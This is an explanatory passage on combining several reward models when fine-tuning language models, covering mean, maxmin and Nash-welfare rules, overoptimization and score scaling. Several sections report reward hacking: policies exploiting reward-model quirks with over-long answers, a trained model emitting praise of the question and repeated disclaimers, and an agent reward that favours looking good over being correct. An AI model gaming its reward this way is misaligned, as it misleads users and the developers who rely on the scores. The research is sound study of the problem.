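# Worst-case, maxmin and Nash-welfare aggregation of reward models in language model fine-tuning

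## Reward models, how training exploits them, and why several are combined

Reward model aggregation combines scores from several reward models into one signal for fine-tuning a language model. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a number, how much people would like the response. Developers train it on comparisons between responses, then adjust the language model so that its output scores higher. When they have several reward models, sometimes one for each group of people, they must also decide how to combine the scores, usually by averaging them.

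Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. Preference fine-tuning is now used alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It targets style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and Lambert notes that the reward for these is at best a proxy for the real objective.

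### From comparisons to scores

Annotators, who may be people or AI systems, see one prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to hidden scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

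P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

Developers train the reward model by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the other one. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The reward model often starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned language model, with an added layer that outputs a single number.

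The formula uses only differences between scores, so the data don't determine where zero lies. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that it doesn't change the best policy either. This is harmless with one reward model, but not when someone takes the lower of two models' scores, because each model has its own arbitrary zero.

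### Training against the score

The policy π is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Preference fine-tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference fine-tuning. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

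The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's old probability is multiplied by the exponential of its score divided by β, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of their combined probability when β = 1 and 99.995% when β = 0.1. With a weak penalty (a small β), the policy therefore strongly favors a response that scores only modestly higher. Computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible text, which is infeasible, so developers approximate the solution by other methods.

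Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the network's weights. Researchers commonly give its divergence from the reference as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound, not an equality. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. When each response is improbable and n is not too large, samples rarely repeat and the formula is close to exact.

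Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the model's weights by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them, subtracting the KL penalty from the scores and making a small update. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward, and the update depends on how far each response's reward is above or below that estimate.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, drops the critic used in PPO. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GRPO greatly reduces training resources compared with PPO. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The "group" in the name is this batch of responses, not a group of people.

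Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward through the policy, as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

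Developers can minimize the DPO loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling during training. Since DPO has no explicit scores to combine, any aggregation has to happen in the data or in the losses.

### Overoptimization

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In preference fine-tuning, this problem is called overoptimization: past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring overoptimization directly would be expensive because it would require human judgements at many stages of many training runs.

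*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost of hiring people by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against the proxies alone. They could then measure the gold score at any stage of optimization.

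The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, Gao and colleagues found

- for best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- for PPO: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Policy size made little difference to the turning point, which came at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

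In these PPO runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty's weight. The penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how strongly training optimized the reward model's score but did not make the reward model more reliable, which is one reason to look beyond the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

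Gao and colleagues think quality falls, rather than levelling off, mainly because the policy starts to produce responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may score length itself, and optimization will then push the policy towards answers far longer than any reader wants. They had seen policies do this in other experiments. Ordinary noise also makes the proxy score overstate the improvement. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, choosing responses for a high proxy score selects equally for quality and for noise, so half of the apparent gain is not real. Noise of this kind slows the true gain but does not reverse it.

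Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, although DPO has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of which response was better in place of a gold score, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO-type methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

More preference data helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In a simplified model, where true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, they proved that no method can gain more than

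s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the maximum divergence allowed for the policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) sets the limit. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), there is no information to guide further optimization. Because M is inside a logarithm, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about a tenth if p is 1.

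Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that best-of-n could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and a straight line in M only 57.1%, which rules out linear returns. The exact formula is less certain, because plain log M explained 99.0% and the statistical test could not separate that difference from chance. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, however, the test favoured √(log M). They left human preferences and policy training to future work.

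Gao and colleagues point out that the gold-model design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, and that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings. The design also assumes that every response has a single true score, an assumption that can fail when the labels come from many people.

### Error and conflict

There are two quite different reasons for having several reward models, and the same set of scores means different things under each.

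One reason to combine reward models is that any single model makes errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with the same settings. They varied only the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. All five members estimate the same thing, so wherever they differ, at least one is wrong. The hope is that a response that exploits a quirk of one member will not exploit the other four. An ensemble also takes less compute to train than a larger reward model, because it requires several rounds of fine-tuning but no new pretraining.

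The other reason to combine reward models is that each represents different people, or a different principle such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and these can conflict. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) constructed an example from film reviews in which a majority of annotators wanted positive sentiment regardless of length, while a minority wanted short responses regardless of sentiment. Even perfectly accurate reward models for the two groups would disagree.

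A single reward model hides this conflict by averaging the groups' preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues show that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons recovers the groups' preference probabilities, averaged by their share of the data. Suppose 70% of the comparisons come from a group that picks response A nine times in ten, and 30% from a group that picks it one time in ten. The pooled probability is 66%, a mild preference that neither group holds, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.66 points for A. Under the exact solution above, with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives response A more than 99.8% of the time. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh explain more generally that one reward model compresses many judgements into a majoritarian compromise, and that optimization then concentrates the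 policy's behaviour around it.

A model can match average preferences while serving no group well. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case of two equal-sized groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall 50% exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

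This example shows how one low score counts under each of the two readings. A user asks how to treat a mild burn. Response A is long and detailed, and three reward models give it 5, 5 and 1. Response B is brief and gets 3 from each.

Suppose the three models differ only by random seed. Then response A has one true quality, and the score of 1 is a warning that the two 5s may be mistaken, perhaps because two models missed bad advice in the answer. A cautious developer would prefer B until someone checks A. If a doctor checks it and finds nothing wrong, the low score was a mistake and developers can disregard it.

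Suppose instead that each reward model represents a different group's preferences, and the third group wants short answers. The score of 1 is then correct. More annotation would only confirm it, and no expert can show that the group is wrong to want brevity. The remaining decision is how much the third group should lose so that the other two can gain, which is a question of fairness. The two 5s now show how many groups benefit from the answer, whereas if the disagreement came from error, they would be imperfect evidence of its quality.

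Reward models can disagree because people's preferences conflict or because a model is wrong. Developers who mistake conflict for error will dismiss a minority's wishes as noise and average them away. If they mistake error for conflict, they will give a faulty model a veto, as though it represented a group of people.

The data do not always show whether annotators disagree by mistake or because they want different things. Coste and colleagues report that human annotators typically agree with one another 60 to 75% of the time, and they imitated this by flipping a quarter of the labels at random, which treats disagreement as noise. Shapira and colleagues hold that such disagreements are often substantive. An agreement rate alone cannot settle the question, because 75% of the labels will favour one response whether a quarter of all labels are slips or a quarter of the annotators sincerely prefer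 the other response. Telling these cases apart requires records of each annotator's choices across many prompts, which would show whether the same people keep dissenting in the same way.

Three rules for combining the scores recur in this field. The mean lets a high score make up for a low one. The minimum uses only the lowest score. The Nash product multiplies each group's gain over a fixed starting point, so a near-zero gain for one group makes the whole product small. For the burn question, the long answer scores higher under the mean, 3.67 to 3, but the short one scores higher under the minimum, 3 to 1, and narrowly under the Nash product, 27 to 25, with gains counted from zero.

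## Choosing a rule for combining the scores

The burn question showed that the choice of rule can decide what a model learns to write. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained separate reward models for twelve principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and tried seven rules for combining their scores into one reward.

The table applies these rules to a small example. Two reward models score three responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 10 and 1, B gets 4 and 4, and C gets 7 and 3. In the formulas, r₁ to rₙ are the scores of one response and r̄ is their mean.

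| Rule | Formula | A (10, 1) | B (4, 4) | C (7, 3) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, equal weights | Σ wᵢrᵢ | 5.5 | 4 | 5 | A |
| Median | middle score | 5.5 | 4 | 5 | A |
| Minimum (worst-case score) | min rᵢ | 1 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Lower quantile, α = 1/3 | score with a share α of the scores at or below it | 1 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Soft minimum, T = 1 | Σ sᵢrᵢ, with sᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T) | 1.00 | 4 | 3.07 | B |
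| Uncertainty-weighted score, λ = 0.1 | r̄ − λ × (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² | 3.48 | 4 | 4.6 | C |
| Nash product | (r₁ × … × rₙ)^(1/n) | 3.16 | 4 | 4.58 | C |

The root in the Nash product changes no ranking. It only brings the result back to the scale of the scores.

Williams took the weights for a weighted mean from a logistic regression on human preference data. The reward model for sycophancy got a negative weight, because the responses people had preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they had rejected. A developer who doesn't want a flattering model can set this weight to zero, or make it positive, without collecting new data. Doing so slightly lowered agreement with the dataset. Once the weights are fixed, a weighted mean is just another reward function, so in theory it offers nothing that a single reward model could not. In practice, it helps because a narrow principle is easier to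 specify than "what people like".

The median doesn't depend on how far a dissenting score is from the others. The long burn answer, with scores of 5, 5 and 1, has a median of 5. Ignoring the 1 is sensible if it comes from a faulty reward model, but harsh on the people it represents if it comes from a group. The lower quantile is a compromise between the median and the minimum. With twelve scores and α = 1/3, it is roughly the fourth-lowest score, so it wouldn't depend on how low the three lowest scores are.

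The soft minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score each have a setting that controls how much more cautious they are than the mean. In the example, the soft minimum picks B at a temperature T of 1, C at T = 10 and A at T = 100. The uncertainty-weighted score picks A when λ is below about 0.03, C between 0.03 and 0.25, and B above that.

Both rules also have the defect that a higher score from one reward model can lower the total. To keep training tractable, Williams asks that a rule be monotonic, which in practice excludes this. With λ = 0.5, response C's total would rise from 3 to about 3.4 if its score of 7 dropped to 4, because the drop removes most of the disagreement. At T = 1, the soft minimum combines scores of 1 and 4 into 1.14, but scores of 1 and 2 into 1.27. For an ensemble, this is defensible, since a wide spread suggests that the high score is a mistake. For groups, a response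 can lose reward because one group likes it more, even if no group likes it less.

### From the mean to the minimum

The mean, the Nash product and the minimum belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((r₁^p + … + rₙ^p) / n)^(1/p), for p up to 1

At p = 1 the formula gives the mean. It is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the Nash product, and it approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) notes that lowering p never raises the result for a given set of positive scores. The choice of p determines how much a high score can make up for a low one. Response A wins when p is above about 0.73, C wins when p is between about −1.6 and 0.73, and B wins when p is lower.

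*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) adds weights to the family and gives each group of users its own weights and p. One group can then insist on responses with no low scores while another accepts trade-offs. The formulas need positive scores, which Bradley-Terry reward models do not guarantee, so developers must first shift or transform the scores.

### Making low scores count more

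Another approach is to apply a nonlinear function to each score before adding the scores together. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) object to two features of a plain sum. Several slightly good scores can mask one that is dangerously low, and a one-point gain counts the same whether the original score was unacceptable or already satisfactory.

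The Inada reward transformation is named after conditions that economists impose on utility functions, under which each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. It has three settings: a threshold τ for an acceptable score, a penalty slope β below the threshold, and a curvature γ above it.

IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

where U(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln c when γ = 1

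With β = 2 and γ = 1, the transformation is linear below the threshold, where each point is worth 2. Above the threshold it is logarithmic, so a point is worth about 1 just above the threshold and about 0.1 nine points above it. If every score is above its threshold, adding these logarithms gives the same ranking as a Nash product with gains measured from one point below each threshold. The linear part covers scores a point or more below the threshold, where the logarithm would be undefined. Applied to both scores in the three-response example, the transformation picks C with a threshold of 2 and B with a threshold of 4.

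Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the transformation on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, transformed only the harmlessness score, and added the two. They chose τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1 by searching on validation data. They trained the comparison model on the sum of the untransformed scores and used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, to judge pairs of answers.

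On harmlessness, the judge called 55% of the pairs ties. The model trained on the transformed reward won 75% of the rest, or 61% overall if a tie counts as half a win. On helpfulness it won 52%, so the gain in safety came with no measurable loss of helpfulness. The model trained on the plain sum had also learned some tricks. When asked for ideas about what makes up a culture, it produced praise for the question, a smiley face and then repeated statements that it was not a doctor. The answer from the model trained on the transformed reward was about community and belonging.

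Using the doubled penalty without the logarithmic curve gave preference rates of 57% for harmlessness and 59% for helpfulness, about as good overall as the full transformation. With the curve alone, the model became evasive and helpfulness fell to 27%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the doubled penalty for harmful answers. The experiment did not include a plain sum with a larger weight on harmlessness, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from bending the score and how much from emphasizing safety.

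### One response at a time or on average

All the formulas so far combine the scores of a single response. A developer can also average each reward model's scores over everything the policy writes, and then apply the rule to those averages. For the minimum, the two versions are

- per response: maximize E[minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)]
- over expected rewards: maximize minᵢ E[rᵢ(x, y)]

The second is the maxmin objective. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first "expected scalarized returns" and the second "scalarized expected returns". *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains the distinction.

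Suppose two groups value three responses at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The per-response minimum is 0 for the first two and 0.4 for the third, so a policy that maximizes it always gives the third. But a policy that flips a coin between the first two gives each group 0.5 on average, so it scores higher under the maxmin objective than always giving the third, which gives each group 0.4.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) argues for the per-response version using almost the same example, but with Nash welfare instead of the minimum. The coin flip leaves one group with nothing every time and looks fair only in the long run. For the minimum, the Nash product and any other concave rule, the average of the per-response values is never higher than the value computed from the average scores, by Jensen's inequality. The gap between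 the two comes from this kind of alternation.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends the per-response version when a single run matters most, and the version over expected rewards when the policy runs many times and the rewards add up. Someone who asks once about a burn gets one answer, and a good average over other responses doesn't help them. A group that uses an assistant every day may accept losing on some prompts if it wins on others. But the expected reward is also an average over prompts, so a group can do badly on one whole topic under the maxmin objective if its overall average is high enough.

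When the reward models in an ensemble are error-prone, it is natural to combine their scores separately for each response, because high scores on other responses don't make a suspect response safer.

Whether a rule is applied to expected rewards or to each response can decide whether a compromise wins. In an example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), half of a population values three options at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. If the policy must settle on one option, as the paper assumes in that part of its analysis, both the Nash product and the minimum pick the middle one. If the policy may randomize, a coin flip between the two extremes also gives everyone 1/2 on average, so a rule applied to expected rewards does not favor the middle option over the coin flip, but a rule applied to each response does.

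*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, which is to apply the rule at every step of a longer interaction and add up the results. This is the same as the per-response version when a reward model scores one complete response, but the two differ in a conversation with many turns. A developer would then have to decide whether each reply must satisfy every group, or only the conversation as a whole.

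The difficulty of the computation also depends on the setting. Fan and colleagues prove that in sequential tasks, finding the policy with the highest expected Nash welfare is intractable, as is approximating it arbitrarily closely. This is partly because the best choice depends on the past. For example, an assistant shopping for a household with conflicting tastes in dessert needs to know who got their favourite last week. In ordinary preference fine-tuning, however, each response is a single step, so PPO or GRPO can use the combined score like any other reward. Rules that combine expected rewards are harder to use here, because the averages can't be computed from a single response.

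### How a rule over averages chooses the weights

A weighted mean gives the same result whether a developer combines the scores for each response and then averages over responses, or averages each reward model's scores before combining them. Maxmin and Nash welfare over expected rewards are not weighted means, but if the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, the best policy under either rule also maximizes some weighted sum of the expected rewards.

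Let vᵢ(π) be the expected reward of group i under policy π. The lowest of several numbers equals the smallest weighted average that anyone can form from them, since that average puts all its weight on the lowest number. The maxmin objective, with the usual KL penalty, is therefore

max over π, min over w: Σ wᵢvᵢ(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to one. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use Sion's minimax theorem to swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. The theorem applies because the expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. After the swap, the problem is to find the best policy for each set of weights and then choose the weights for which this best value is lowest. The maxmin policy is the best policy for those weights, w*. It is the exact solution for a single reward model, with Σ w*ᵢrᵢ(x, y) as the score.

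Only groups tied for the lowest expected reward can have a positive weight. Wang and colleagues also show that this policy is a weighted geometric mean of the policies that training on each reward alone would produce. Developers who already have those policies can combine them this way instead of running more reinforcement learning.

Nash welfare needs a different argument. Its objective is

Σ log(vᵢ(π) − dᵢ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

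where dᵢ is the disagreement point of group i, the level from which its gain counts. Let π* be the best policy under this objective, and set each group's weight to the slope of the logarithm at that policy:

wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ(π*) − dᵢ)

Suppose some other policy π did better than π* on the weighted sum Σ wᵢvᵢ minus the same KL penalty. Because this weighted objective is concave, mixing a small share t of π into π* raises it by at least an amount proportional to t. The Nash objective changes by the same amount, apart from an error of order t², so it also rises when t is small enough. This contradicts the fact that π* is the best policy under the Nash objective, so π* must also be the best policy for the weighted sum minus the penalty.

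Under Nash welfare, a group that has gained 1 point gets four times the marginal weight of a group that has gained 4. The weights need not add up to one, and rescaling them only requires rescaling β by the same factor.

The three-response example shows the same thing in numbers, if the scores stand for expected rewards, gains are measured from zero and there is no KL penalty. The Nash product picks C, which has values of 7 and 3. The matching weights are the reciprocals of these values, 1/7 and 1/3, or 0.3 and 0.7 after rescaling. These weights give A a total of 3.7, B 4.0 and C 4.2, so the weighted sum also picks C. A wins if the first reward model's weight is above 0.4, and B wins if it is below 0.25, as it does under maxmin.

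The nonlinear rules are still useful because a developer can't work out the right weights in advance. The weights depend on the result, so nobody can calculate 1/7 and 1/3 without knowing that the policy will end up at 7 and 3. Fan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a delivery company whose AI system neglects some locations. Engineers raise the reward for deliveries there and soon find that other locations are losing out. A rule over expected rewards adjusts the weights until they fit the outcome they produce.

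Xiong and Singh write that linear aggregation rules out policies that favour the worst-performing objective. The claim holds if the weights are fixed in advance or the rule is applied to each response separately, but it is too strong for expected rewards when the weights can change. Their own algorithm relies on this exception, replacing the nonlinear problem with a series of linear ones, each with new weights.

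Without a KL penalty, the right weights may not single out the right policy. In the coin-flip example, equal weights make any mixture of the first two responses equally good, including one that always favours the same group. The KL penalty breaks such ties. With β = 0.1 and three equally likely responses under the reference policy, the solution gives the first two about 42% each and the third 16%, and each group gets 0.48. The proof also may not hold for a real network, which can't represent every distribution over responses. If the network could produce only one fixed response, for instance, the proof would fail because mixing would be impossible.

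The equivalence also fails for rules that combine the scores separately for each response. The per-response minimum picks (0.4, 0.4) over (1, 0) and (0, 1). A weighted sum with weights w and 1 − w gives these responses 0.4, w and 1 − w. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights make the sum pick (0.4, 0.4). The per-response Nash product also picks (0.4, 0.4), so fixed weights cannot reproduce its choice either. In effect, the minimum puts all the weight on whichever reward model gives the lowest score, and this can change from one response to the next. A per-response rule can therefore lead to policies that tuning the weights would never find, while a rule over expected rewards mainly saves developers the search for weights.

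### Arguments for and against each rule

The case for the mean is utilitarian. A one-point gain counts equally whoever receives it, and the best policy is the one with the largest total. The mean also suits reward models because preference data do not determine the zero of each model's scores, and adding a constant to all of one group's scores does not change which policy has the highest mean. According to Zhong and colleagues, six standard axioms lead to the power means, and the mean is the only one of these with this property, called independence of individual zeros.

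The main objection to the mean is that it doesn't account for how reward is distributed among users. Fan and colleagues point out that, with equal weights, it ranks giving one user 10 and another 0 above giving both 4. It fails the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning for an AI agent, describes a practical version of the same problem. Its reward added points for a correct answer and for grounding the answer in evidence, and subtracted penalties for cost and redundancy. Because looking like a good agent is often easier than being right, a model can score well on the easier terms while neglecting correctness.

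The egalitarian argument for the minimum is that the worst-off group has the strongest claim to improvement. Williams links the rule to the philosopher John Rawls and considers it useful where a developer wants a guaranteed level of performance on every objective. The minimum gives the strongest protection of the three rules to a group that the majority would otherwise outvote.

The weakness of maximizing the minimum score is that it ignores every higher score. The rule prefers (4, 4) to (3.9, 100), and treats (4, 4) and (4, 9) as equal unless developers add a tie-breaker, such as comparing the next-lowest scores. Williams warns that it can lead to overly conservative policies. It also requires the reward models to share a common zero and scale.

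Nash welfare comes from the theory of bargaining. John Nash considered two people who can gain from an agreement and who fall back on a disagreement point if they fail to reach one. He showed that a few conditions on a reasonable agreement lead to maximizing the product of their gains. Kaneko and Nakamura extended the approach to any number of people in 1979. Williams credits them with showing that the Nash product is the only rule that satisfies four properties together:

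- Pareto optimality: no available alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off.
- Symmetry: swapping the names of the groups changes nothing.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one group's scores by a positive constant does not change the choice.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that was not chosen does not change the choice.

Nash welfare differs from the other rules mainly in being scale invariant. If the second reward model's scores in the three-response example were all ten times larger, the mean would switch from A to B and the minimum from B to A, but the Nash product would still pick C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is less useful for choosing between the rules, because any rule that maximizes a fixed formula, including the mean, satisfies it. Nash welfare also rewards balanced scores while still counting improvements in the higher ones,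 which is why Zhong and colleagues use it as their main example.

The main objection to Nash welfare is that its choice of policy can depend on the disagreement point, the score from which each group's gains are counted. If gains are counted from −20 instead of 0, the product picks A, because adding a large constant to every gain makes the product behave much like a sum. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the constant they add to keep rewards positive can change the best policy. Subtracting a separate baseline for each group avoids an arbitrary zero, but then someone has to justify the baselines. If they are the groups' scores under the reference policy, a group which that policy serves badly starts from a low baseline, and the rule counts only improvements from there.

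Scale invariance also has a drawback. A group that cares intensely about an issue gets no more influence than one that barely cares, because multiplying a group's scores by a constant doesn't change the outcome. A utilitarian would object that this discards the information that should decide the matter, but if a developer's reward models have arbitrary scales, their scores may never have contained that information.

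### Rules in published training recipes

Few developers describe exactly how they combine reward models, but some have used rules other than a sum. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) was trained with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. If a prompt was marked as safety-related or a response's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score alone. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score alone. Being helpful therefore could not make up for a safety score below the threshold.

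OpenAI used a product for GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain, earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. The newer method judges the answer itself. For safety-related prompts, one reward model scores how well the response follows the content policy, with s = 1 for full compliance and s = 0 for a severe violation. Another scores helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

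r = h × s

An answer that severely violates the rules earns no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal earns little because its helpfulness score, h, is low. That score includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining why the model can't assist or offering a safer alternative, so a model can still earn a high reward when a direct answer would break the rules.

This rule multiplies the two scores for each response. The multiplication is the same as in the Nash product, but the scores represent goals rather than groups of people. Both scores have a meaningful zero, so there is no need to choose a disagreement point. However, the product is a strict veto on unsafe responses only when s is exactly 0. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.2 scores 0.2, twice as much as a perfectly safe refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1. The rule therefore depends heavily on how reliably the safety model gives serious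 violations a zero.

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one with the new method, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT use. The model trained with the new method was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and similarly safe on malicious ones. The models differed in their supervised training as well as in the reward, and the comparison did not include a model trained on h + s. The results therefore support the method as a whole but provide little evidence on whether multiplying the scores was better than adding them.

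Other training recipes avoid learned rewards where possible. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which a program can check every answer for correctness. The developers chose this partly because noise from a separate reward model could have dominated the training signal.

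## Putting the scores on a common scale

OpenAI could multiply its two scores because both ran from 0 to 1, with an agreed meaning at each end. Reward models trained on comparisons have no such fixed points. Two models that predict every choice equally well can give scores that differ by a constant, and two groups that care equally about an issue can have scores of very different sizes. The winning response may then depend on each model's arbitrary zero point and the spread of its scores.

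### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding any offset C(x) to a reward model's scores for prompt x doesn't change its training loss. For example, a reward model could score all answers about burns 3 points higher and all answers about taxes 2 points lower with the same loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and median of an ensemble's scores are meaningless if its members have different offsets.

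The spread of the scores isn't free in the same way, because doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities. But it reflects how consistently annotators choose, not how much they care. Suppose a group values response y at u(x, y) and chooses with noise of size τ:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)) / τ)

The reward model then learns u/τ, plus an offset. If two groups both value the better response one point more, but τ is 0.5 in the first group and 2 in the second, the first group picks it 88% of the time and the second 62%. Their reward models score it 2 points and 0.5 points higher, respectively. A developer cannot tell from the comparisons whether the first group cares more or just makes fewer mistakes.

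Some researchers set this factor by hand. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), a robotics paper, uses a baseline method that multiplies the reward inside the Bradley-Terry formula by 0.5, 3 or 10, depending on the task. An 88% preference means a reward difference of 4 points when the factor is 0.5 and 0.2 points when it is 10.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use two corrections to show that how consistently annotators prefer a response differs from how much the improvement matters. One correction removes an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Annotators would choose the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would score the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only data on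 which response won can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

The scores can also depend on which responses the annotators compared. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this happens whenever the true preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Two groups with identical preferences could then get different reward models because they saw different responses, and there may be no shift or rescaling that makes the two models' scores match.

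*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a single reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of its scores keeps the same response on top. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-n sampling. It isn't enough for training with a KL penalty, where the differences between scores determine how far the probabilities move, or for combining several models.

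### What each rule tolerates

Suppose each score rᵢ becomes aᵢrᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive. The mean becomes

(1/n) Σ aᵢrᵢ + (1/n) Σ bᵢ

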